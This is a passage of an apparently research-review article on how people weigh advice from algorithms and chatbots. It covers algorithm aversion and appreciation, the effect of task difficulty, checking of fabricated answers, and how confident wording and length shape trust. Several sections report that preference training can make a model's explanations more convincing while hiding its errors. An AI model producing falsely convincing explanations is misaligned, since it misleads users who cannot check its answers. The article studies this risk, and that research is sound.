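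Members of the public underused the algorithm too, even though they gave its advice more weight than a person's. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 participants exactly where the advice came from. One group received the estimate of a single person picked from a pool of 314, and the other received an algorithm's estimate based on all 314. Participants gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The right weights were about 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm, because an average of 314 guesses is far better than one guess.

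### After people see the algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how people respond to an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. Other researchers often cite it as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general, but Logg and colleagues point out that it supports a narrower claim.

In the first of the paper's five studies, 361 participants forecast how successful business students had been, as a percentile of their class, from their applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. In a practice stage, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each followed by the true result. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. A later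 study, with 1,036 participants, used the airline-passenger task that Logg and colleagues borrowed for Experiment 3. Collins counts the choices in the first study from the original data in *An example data analysis*, and does the same for the larger study in *Reproducing the original findings*.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model: business students | Chose the model: airline passengers |
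|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

The model was more accurate than the participants in every study. Its forecasts of the students' success were off by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' by 27. In the airline task, its error was about half theirs. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, while seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

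Part of the reason may be that people expected far too much of the model. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts thought on average that the model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They also expected to get about 17 exactly right themselves, when people got 2.

These results are compatible with algorithm appreciation. Participants who had not seen the model err either preferred it or, in the airline task, divided fairly evenly, and nobody in Logg's experiments saw any errors before deciding how far to move toward the advice. This timing matters for fabrications, because Dietvorst's participants learned the true answer after every forecast, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for an unfamiliar date usually never learns whether the answer was wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors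 they don't see. If so, algorithm aversion does little to protect people from a fabrication that nobody has exposed.

Aversion would also be crude protection. Participants had to accept or reject the model for all ten forecasts at once, so those who rejected it gave up its good forecasts along with its bad ones. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Because participants couldn't judge each forecast separately, the experiments can't show whether seeing errors makes people better at spotting the next one.

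### Three meta-analyses

Because the results conflict, several teams have pooled the experiments statistically in meta-analyses. They express each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In Logg's photograph experiment, the d was 0.42 in favour of the algorithm.

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, pooled 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. They argue that people prefer AI only if they see it as more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task calls for treating someone as an individual. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), patients often prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI system for diagnosing skin cancer because they feel their circumstances are unique. People tend to prefer AI for estimating a painting's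 period, another MIT Sloan example.

The pattern held when the researchers divided the data in other ways. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* splits the tasks at the median on both conditions and gives an average d of 0.20 in favour of AI where both conditions hold, and between −0.36 and −0.70 where at least one fails. Results vary a lot even where both hold. The 80% prediction interval, the range that should contain four in five results from new settings, runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so an experiment that meets both conditions could easily show aversion.

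A factual question, such as whether a court case exists or when West Ham last played an Israeli club, seems to meet both conditions, because it has the same answer for everyone and most people would expect a computer to be better at looking things up than a random stranger. This is an inference, though, and the analysis offers little evidence about people's reactions to ChatGPT because its list of included articles ends in 2022. Many of the articles deal with robots, job interviews or self-driving cars. The ratings of how capable AI seems came from a separate group of coders, who judged each type of task. They show that people tend to prefer AI for certain tasks, which is weaker evidence that a particular person who thinks highly of AI will follow it more.

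Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found mild aversion to AI overall, with an average d of −0.21 across 440 results from 76,142 people. If responses follow a bell curve, this means the average response to AI is less favourable than about 58% of responses to a human. The aversion has shrunk over two decades, especially in judgments of competence, and the paper's estimate for the most recent years is close to zero. The aversion is also smaller in more realistic experiments, so laboratory conditions may explain some of it.

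The two analyses conflict on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, while Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated physical robots more than disembodied algorithms. The difference may come from which studies each team included, but it is still a reason to be careful with specific claims about which kinds of AI people like.

A third meta-analysis separates people who must decide whether to follow advice from onlookers who only evaluate it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports that decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while onlookers showed no significant preference. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Someone who forwards an answer about another person's tax deadline is in some ways closer to an onlooker than to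 a decision-maker, and may be less cautious than they would be about their own taxes. This is speculative, because nobody in these studies passed anything on.

The result seems to conflict with Logg's experiments, in which people had to give their own final answer and still favoured the algorithm. But those participants risked only a raffle ticket or a small bonus on estimating a stranger's weight or a song's popularity. Both Qin's conditions and the finding on personal relevance imply that resistance to AI would be lowest when the stakes are this small and impersonal.

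### Labels on a chatbot's advice

Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, tested how the adviser's label affects people's use of a language model's answers. In April 2023, 118 students at Berkeley answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions on 25 academic subjects. For each question, they divided 100% of their confidence among four options, received an answer from GPT-3.5, a model behind the early ChatGPT, and divided their confidence again. They read that the adviser was either an "AI chatbot" or an "expert", and some also saw a written justification. WOA here is the share of the remaining confidence that a student moves to the advised answer. If a student gives option B 20%, learns that the adviser chose B, and raises it to 50%, they have moved 30 of a possible 80 points, so their WOA is 0.375.

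Neither the label nor the justification had a statistically significant effect on WOA. Among students who saw no justification, the chatbot label added about 0.03, with a margin of error of roughly 0.12. The true effect could therefore be as large as the one in Logg's matchmaking experiment, and Zhang calculates that detecting effects of the size measured would take about four times as many students. This was also a harder test for the chatbot, because it was compared with an expert, while Logg's algorithm was compared with a stranger. If the true difference is close to zero, students gave a chatbot's advice about as much weight as an expert's.

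The students gave both advisers' answers too little weight. The average WOA was 0.367, and the best single value would have been 0.61. When students put less than 10% of their confidence on the adviser's answer, it was right 42% of the time. They underestimated the model in 10 of the 25 subjects, including history, government and geography, and overestimated it in elementary mathematics. This is roughly what one would expect from people who think of a computer as a calculator. Current models are very good at mathematics, but the mistake shows how a reasonable belief about machines in general can mislead people about a particular one.

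Students were also bad at choosing when to listen to the adviser. Zhang measured their error with the Brier score, on which lower is better. They scored 0.673, but would have scored 0.588 if they had given every answer their own average weight of 0.367 instead of judging each case separately. This was largely because they tended to ignore an answer completely or accept it too fully. They kept misjudging the adviser over as many as 40 questions, even though they saw the correct answer after each one.

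Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, found that students relied much more on ChatGPT's advice than on their peers'. At the University of Osaka, 87 students read 30 news articles, some partly or wholly written by an older language model, and estimated what percentage of each article a human had written. They then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or another student and could revise their own. The average weight on advice (WOA), the fraction of the distance towards the advice that students moved their estimates, was 0.592 for ChatGPT and 0.326 for fellow students.

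The two sources gave different advice, unlike in Logg's experiments, but it was almost equally good. On a scale where 1 is perfect and answering 50% every time would score 0.603, GPT-4's estimates averaged 0.721, the students' 0.719, and the participants' own first estimates about 0.71. Compared with the usual benchmark, a weight of 0.5, the participants gave ChatGPT's advice slightly too much weight and their peers' advice much too little.

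In 2025 Fu and Hanaki repeated the experiment with 133 new students and added advice from academic linguists. The WOA was 0.551 for the linguists, 0.505 for ChatGPT and 0.322 for students from the earlier sessions. The linguists' estimates averaged only 0.692, slightly worse than the students' own, though only the students had a financial incentive to be accurate. Participants couldn't know this, and "linguistic expert" sounds like the right person to ask. ChatGPT may have benefited similarly in the earlier comparison, since an AI system sounds like a good judge of whether AI wrote something. It may not have this advantage in other tasks. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues that found no general tendency to rely more on AI than on peers when estimating numbers.

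### How much of uptake the label explains

Fu and Hanaki also asked participants whether generative AI or humans would do better at the task. Those who received advice from the source they rated higher gave it more weight. In the first sessions they answered this question after all 30 articles, so the experience may have shaped the belief, but the pattern was similar in 2025, when participants answered beforehand. How often someone used ChatGPT in daily life made no difference. Zhang did find that students with more experience of chatbots gave the chatbot more weight, but the effect was only marginally significant, and ChatGPT was then less than six months old. Overall, what people believe about AI's ability at the task in hand seems to be a better guide to uptake than how much they use it. (General trust in AI, as a personal trait, is something else again.)

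Logg's experiments make the size of the effect easier to judge, because the advice was the same under both labels. In the photograph experiment, people moved 0.45 of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 0.30 of the way towards other people's, so two-thirds of the movement would have happened without the algorithm label. That share was 57% for the songs and 68% for romantic attraction. A favourable belief about machines therefore adds a good deal to how far people follow advice, but most of the movement in these experiments came from their willingness to take some notice of an answer from anybody.

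All of this advice except Zhang's was a bare number, so people had to judge it by its source. Zhang's experiment, which showed the model's written reasoning to some students and not others, didn't support the idea that the label matters less when an answer comes with fluent reasons. The chatbot label added slightly more weight when there was a justification, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Justifications did seem to help in another way, since in an exploratory analysis only the students who saw them gave noticeably more weight to correct answers than to wrong ones.

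Zhang also describes an essay-writing experiment that bears more directly on whether people pass content on. People valued ChatGPT's work less than a human author's, but they rated the content itself equally and were no less willing to share it. If that holds more widely, telling people that a chatbot wrote something may lower their opinion of the author without stopping them from passing it on.

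Outside the laboratory, people who type a question into a chatbot nearly always know they are asking a machine, so the label can't explain why they accept one answer and reject another. The people they pass an answer to may see no label, as happened with Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group. The explanation must therefore lie in the question or the answer. Among the factors that varied from question to question in Zhang's experiment, how well students knew the subject had the clearest influence. They gave the adviser about six percentage points more weight on subjects they were uncomfortable with than on those they felt comfortable with, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or an expert.

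## Experiments on how task difficulty changes reliance

Zhang's students gave the adviser more weight in subjects they were uncomfortable with, but people uncomfortable with chemistry may differ from confident ones in many other ways. To isolate the effect of difficulty, researchers have to give the same people easy and hard versions of one task. In the largest experiments of this kind, people relied considerably more on advice in the hard version, whoever it came from. They also seem to have got worse at telling good advice from bad, which matters more for fabrications than the increase in reliance does.

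### Counting crowds in photographs

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments in which about 1,500 people estimated the size of crowds in ten photographs. The five hard photographs had crowds of up to 5,000 people. The five easy ones, with as few as 15, were enlarged corners of the hard ones, so the two sets differed in little except the number of people. After a first estimate, participants saw advice labelled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people, and then estimated again. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number, whatever its label. Participants were slower, less accurate and less confident on the hard photographs, as the researchers had intended.

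In Experiment 1, difficulty raised the weight on advice (WOA) by 0.15 on average. The algorithm label added about 0.11 on easy pictures and slightly more on hard ones. Adding up the coefficients gives these differences, with crowd advice on an easy picture as the starting point:

| | Advice labelled as the crowd's | Advice labelled as an algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| Easy picture | 0 | +0.108 |
| Hard picture | +0.132 | +0.276 |

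The paper's title refers to the extra weight people gave to algorithms' advice on hard pictures. This effect was small but consistent, at 0.036 in this experiment and between 0.035 and 0.038 in all three. When the advice came from a crowd instead of an algorithm, difficulty raised its weight by almost four times as much.

The label's own effect was less stable. In Experiment 2, where each of 514 participants saw both labels, the algorithm's advantage shrank from about 0.065 on hard pictures to 0.027 on easy ones, which was not statistically significant.

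In Experiment 3, half the advice was 100% too high. People gave this advice less weight than good advice. The reduction was 0.11 when the advice came from the crowd and more than 0.14 when it came from the algorithm, so people penalised the algorithm more for the same error, even though nobody told them the right answers.

But the penalty for bad advice depended on how hard the picture was. Bogert and colleagues report a further coefficient of −0.146 for good advice on hard pictures. They say only that people respond to quality and difficulty together, but the way they coded the data implies that the penalties of 0.11 and 0.14 apply to the easy pictures and almost disappear on the hard ones. This makes sense, because someone who sees 15 people and reads "30" can count again, while someone looking at 2,000 people has little reason to object to "4,000". If this reading is right, difficulty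 made people follow advice more and also left them largely unable to notice when it was wrong.

Few newer studies with language models set difficulty this carefully. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) pairs easy and hard versions of everyday tasks, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five, but it studies how much people use AI and how much they think it helps. In a simulation, *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), overreliance rises from about 0.02 to 0.38 as tasks get harder, but the agents are software following the modellers' rules, so the result isn't evidence about people.

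### Hard for the person or hard for the adviser

Bogert and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Francesca Gino and Don Moore for the idea that people take more advice on harder tasks, but that paper now offers little support. In November 2024, Moore wrote that a replication had failed to confirm its results and that he was unsure what to think about its claims. His comment appears on Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, part of a project in which Gino's co-authors record who handled the data in their joint papers. The 0.15 from Experiment 1 doesn't depend on the 2007 paper, but it comes from a single type of task.

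Two other studies conflict with the finding that difficulty increases reliance on algorithms in particular. In Logg's photograph experiment, how difficult participants found the task did not predict how much they relied on the advice. But they all judged the same photograph, so only their opinion of its difficulty varied, and those who called it hard may just have been modest.

According to Bogert and colleagues, the other study, *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020), found that people instead relied less on algorithms as questions got harder. It analysed an eight-month tournament in which people forecast real-world outcomes, such as the exchange rate of the South Korean won, and some of them could see a statistical model's forecast. By comparing them with a group that saw no model, the researchers estimated that forecasters who saw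 the model gave their own beliefs an average weight of 0.86, leaving 0.14 for the model.

The results may differ because questions that are harder for people are not always harder for the algorithm. In Bogert's first two experiments, the algorithm was exactly right about a crowd of 15 and a crowd of 5,000. An exchange rate that people struggle to predict is often hard for a model to predict too, so relying on the model less may be sensible.

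A chatbot experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) fits this explanation. In it, 199 people answered six factual multiple-choice questions with web search and help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which gave each person three right and three wrong answers. How hard participants thought a question was for the chatbot predicted their agreement with it better than anything else, including whether it was right. A difficulty rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 84% lower odds of agreeing. Participants gave these ratings after answering, so some may have rejected the chatbot's answer first and then called the question hard. Believing a question was hard for the chatbot also did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it lowered agreement with both by nearly as much (coefficients of −1.55 for right answers and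 −1.87 for wrong ones).

### Whether to use advice, and how far to move

The rise of 0.15 in average WOA could come from people moving further toward the advice or from more people using it. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* They recruited more than 1,100 people for tasks such as matching paintings to art periods or spotting sarcasm in online comments. Participants marked their answer and their confidence on a slider, saw advice labelled as human or AI, and could then move the slider again. The advice was the same under both labels.

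Labeling the advice as AI or human changed how often people moved the slider to revise their answer. For paintings, they moved it in 52.3% of cases with AI advice and 46.0% with human advice. For sarcasm, they moved it less often with AI advice (34.0%) than with human advice (39.8%), which matches participants' belief that humans are better at sarcasm. Among people who changed their answer, the label made no detectable difference to how far they moved the slider. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore propose an *activation-integration model*, in which a person first decides whether to use the advice (activation) and then how much to change their answer (integration).

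Beliefs about whether AI or humans are better at the task affected only activation, but people's confidence in their first answer affected both stages. Being one standard deviation more confident cut the odds of using the advice by about 44%, and confident people who did use it moved less. (Part of this is mechanical, since someone already at the end of the slider has no room to become more certain.)

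Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't vary difficulty experimentally, but it could plausibly increase reliance by lowering people's confidence. In Bogert's Experiment 1, the effect of difficulty on reliance on crowd advice fell from 0.132 to 0.081 once the model included initial confidence and other controls. If difficulty works partly through confidence, harder tasks should lead more people to use advice at all. That decision matters most for fabrications, because people can't partly adopt a made-up court case the way they can move a numerical estimate partway towards advice.

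### Hard to answer and hard to check

A question can be hard to answer while its answer is easy to check. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do. An invented case citation is harder to check. Its name, court and year look plausible, and the reader can discover that the case doesn't exist only by searching outside the conversation.

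Many people check a chatbot's answer only if it looks wrong. One respondent told Ryser and colleagues, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". This rule catches obvious errors, such as a count of 30 people in a picture of 15, but wrong chatbot answers are rarely so obvious. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers before learning which were correct. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen right answer would be rated above a randomly chosen wrong one only about 55% of the time.

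*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated answers that differed in how hard they were to check. The study gave 162 members of the public answers about three articles on threatened animals, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. Some answers were short facts, such as where a study took place, while others were lists or summaries, such as the threats to a species. Participants judged the lists and summaries less accurately and with less confidence.

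Participants who had the full article to check against accepted 71.5% of all answers, close to the 70% that were right, while those who had only an AI-written explanation accepted 86.5%. The gap came mainly from the lists and summaries and was not significant for short facts. People may accept an answer when checking it is laborious, but a group that saw three extracts from the article tended to accept fewer of the lists and summaries than the full-article group. These comparisons by answer type were exploratory.

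Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, suggest why facts are harder to check than mathematics. They measured whether a model's explanation helps a reader judge its answer, mostly using other AI models as readers. Errors in mathematics were easier to catch when a model compared several answers to the same question and pointed out contradictions, but this did not consistently help with factual questions. Checking each factual claim with a separate, stronger model did help. A calculation contains much of what a reader needs to test it, while the explanation of a factual answer consists of more claims that also need checking.

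More accurate models don't solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues found that the errors these models still made tended to be harder to spot. Preference optimization, a stage of training that steers a model towards the better-rated of two answers, also made errors harder to spot. Before this training, one small model's explanations exposed 71.7% of the wrong answers to school mathematics problems that readers had accepted without an explanation, compared with 60.2% afterwards. The comparison with human readers involved only 19 students and only mathematics, so it is uncertain how far these findings apply to people judging factual claims.

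In the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues, checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants checked somewhat more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they checked wrong answers no more or less often than right ones.

### What the user already knows

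Yazan and colleagues found that when a chatbot was wrong, people who rated themselves one standard deviation more familiar with the topic had about 50% higher odds of agreeing with it. Yet most participants interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar topics.

The choice of wrong answers may explain this, because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results. One question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Somebody who vaguely remembers that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal will recognise that answer, so slight knowledge can make a false answer look more familiar than no knowledge would. An expert might have done better, but the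 experiment measured how familiar people felt with a topic, not what they knew.

Trained people resist AI advice more than untrained people do, whether the advice is wrong or right. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. On the items where GPT-4's verdict was wrong, seeing it raised the tutors' error rate from 51.6% to 66.0% and the public's from 53.6% to 75.5%. But across all versions of the task, the public was right more often (74.7% against 71.2%), because the tutors also overrode correct verdicts. Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the public, so they probably resisted its advice because they relied more on their own judgment, not because they knew more.

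Doctors show a similar pattern. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists about biopsies, and the more experienced ones used advice less often. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts on an art task with professionals on a dermatology task. When wrong advice contradicted a right answer, the non-experts kept their answer 66.6% of the time and the professionals 85.1%. When right advice contradicted a wrong answer, the non-experts switched 30.6% of the time and the professionals only 10.0%. The two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. But both groups gave in to wrong advice slightly more often than they accepted a right correction, so the professionals were more cautious but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

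## Confident wording, length and warmth in chatbot answers

People who can't tell from an answer's content whether it is right may judge it by how it reads. A chatbot can give the same answer firmly or hesitantly, in nine words or a hundred, plainly or with praise and emojis. Researchers have varied these features to see whether they make people believe the answer more. The evidence for an effect is strongest for confident wording, followed by length. Most of the research on ease of reading predates chatbots, and the evidence on warmth is mixed.

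### Confident advisers

The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of taking an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that stocks would rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. Both predicted the same number of stocks correctly, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), but two-thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident one. They thought that adviser knew more, and in the last of the three experiments the adviser's confidence also affected how many correct predictions they thought they had seen.

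Whether an adviser's confidence persuades people depends on whether they can see how accurate the adviser has been. In the second study in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 377 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from five photographs with an adviser's help. The adviser was confident or hesitant, and either right every time or wrong every time. Some participants learned after each estimate how accurate the advice had been, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up a lottery ticket. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice, on a measure much like WOA.

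| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, but those in the other two rows are. Participants who got no information followed the wrong advisers about as closely as the right ones (0.79 and 0.77). Confidence also discouraged checking. When people had to pay to learn how accurate the advice was, 53% of those with a hesitant adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Most chatbot users resemble the participants who got no information or had to pay for it.

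Relying on an adviser's confidence can be reasonable. Sah and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, where advisers expressed the confidence they felt, the confident ones were often more accurate. The habit isn't universal, though. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. A question about whether a court case exists probably falls under that exception, since it has a definite answer that an expert would be expected to know.

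### Confidence in the model and in the reader

A chatbot's confident tone would be useful if it came mainly with right answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. They used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced. The first two answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and the third answered trivia questions in a few words.

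A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, so researchers can measure its confidence without asking it how sure it is. For the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities.

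In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's default explanation and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

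| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

If confidence follows bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained considerable information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the readers. Readers who thought they knew a subject did no better. Among those judging GPT-3.5's answers, the AUC was 0.600 for people who expected to answer more than half of such questions correctly and 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

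To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the judgments into bands by stated confidence and compared each band with the share of answers in it that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of judgments in each band:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\,\bigr|$$

If someone gave every answer a 90% chance of being right and 60% were right, the error would be 0.30. The readers' error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how accurate the answers were.

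The choice of questions may explain some of this overconfidence. The researchers picked questions so that the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is right more often would have started with too high an estimate. That wouldn't explain the poor discrimination, though, because someone who starts too high can still rate right answers above wrong ones.

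Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why the explanations hid the models' uncertainty. Training on people's preferences may favour text that is too convincing, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Also, once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

### Adding "I am not sure"

In the second experiment, 179 other people judged answers in nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence with three lengths. The explanation first stated that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. It then continued at length (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) or briefly (24 to 34 words), or stopped there, at about nine words. Each person saw a question in only one version, and the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

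With all three models, people trusted "sure" answers most, "somewhat sure" answers less, and "not sure" answers least. Steyvers and colleagues found very strong evidence for this effect of wording. The Bayes factors were above 100 every time, meaning the data were over 100 times more probable if wording affected trust than if it didn't.

The instruction to sound unsure sometimes changed the argument as well as the tone. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the right answer is their velocity. In the long hesitant version, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together, but still concluded that their velocities would be the same. Part of the effect of hesitant wording in the longer versions may therefore come from reasons for doubt that the model made up to fit the instruction.

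Hesitant wording can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it follows the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues proposed a simple rule, where p is the model's confidence and θ₁ and θ₂ are two cut-offs:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

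The researchers tested this rule by reanalyzing data from the second experiment, without showing anyone answers worded by it. They kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the rule. If the model's confidence was low, for example, they kept the judgments of people who had seen "not sure" and dropped the rest. Calibration and discrimination were both better in the remaining judgments than with the default explanations.

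The simulation is good evidence that readers can use honest signals of doubt, but it can't show what would happen if they saw such signals every day. They might learn that "not sure" is a reliable warning and heed it more, or they might see it so often that they stop noticing. (Trials in which a chatbot actually voices doubt to its users are a better test of this.)

The rule also didn't make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants judged the model's answer and then chose their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. People who learn that option A is doubtful may still have no idea whether B, C or D is right. But getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones could still lead people to pass on fewer wrong answers, because outside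 the experiment they can keep a doubtful answer to themselves.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that the effect of hedging depends on which messages are hedged. In the study, 210 people read exchanges from a puzzle task in which a "worker" places pieces on instructions from a "helper", and judged whether the worker's moves were right. Hedged messages lowered the worker's apparent confidence from 85.5 to 58.5 out of 100, and people became better at telling right moves from wrong ones. In an exploratory version with 42 people, the hedges depended on a measure of the model's own uncertainty. Apparent confidence fell just as far, to 56.6, but people's ability to tell right moves from wrong ones did not improve similarly. They also accepted only 60.1% of the right moves, compared with 79.0% when there were no hedges. If a model's uncertainty is a poor guide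 to its errors, hedging may mainly lead people to reject right answers.

Very confident wording isn't always the most persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people how likely claims were to be true, or how far they agreed with opinions, before and after reading an AI response. The responses varied in detail (low or high) and confidence (low, medium or high). Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs most. Highly confident ones also moved people towards the AI's position, but were less likely to make them switch sides. People who moved away from the AI's position often did so because they had misread it, and this was more common when the response sounded unsure.

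In that experiment, high confidence meant phrases such as "without a doubt". A chatbot usually states its answer as plain fact, which is probably closer to the medium level, so a fabrication doesn't need emphatic wording to be believed. Hesitation made answers less convincing in both experiments, but the results differ on whether extra assertiveness helps. The experiments also measured different things, since Steyvers's participants rated somebody else's answer and Wu's changed their own beliefs.

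Even well-placed hedges may be lost when an answer is passed on. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems rewrote scientific texts about a hundred times in a row, and people read either the original or the final version. Readers found the rewritten texts more credible and more confident, whether the original was hedged or assertive, although their intentions to act on the information rose less. People don't normally rewrite an email a hundred times, and one rewrite may do little harm. Still, someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an uncertain answer before forwarding it could remove the words that would have warned the recipient.

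### Length and ease of reading

Longer explanations also raised trust in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones (Bayes factor of 25), and more confident with short ones than with none (Bayes factor above 100). The long explanations didn't help them spot errors any better than the short, nine-word ones did (AUC of 0.54 versus 0.57), and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence of no real difference.

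Length is hard to separate from content. A nine-word answer gives no reasons, so comparing it with a short explanation tests whether giving any argument increases trust. Comparing short and long explanations tests length better, but the long version may still contain extra facts. Wu and colleagues varied detail by adding citations, facts and statistics, which lengthen a response and, if true, also give people better grounds for believing it. Length seems to increase trust, but there is less evidence for this than for the effect of confident wording, and the reason is less certain.

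One possible explanation is *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in colours that were easy to read, such as dark blue or red, and others in colours that were harder to read, such as yellow or light blue. Students judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, and the others at about chance level. A statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true, so the students were apparently mistaking ease of reading for a sign of truth.

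The effect was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.13. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process, and has a much larger effect. Dechêne and colleagues estimated that effect at 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies.

Length is only a partial stand-in for fluency. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list contrast, legible handwriting, print fonts, clear sound and a familiar accent among the things that make information easier to process. A long explanation takes more work to read than a short one, so if ease were all that mattered, the nine-word answers should have been the most convincing. People may instead take length as a sign of effort or knowledge. An explanation can also make an unfamiliar answer easier to understand, so fluency may still play a part. Steyvers and colleagues didn't measure how easy people found the text.

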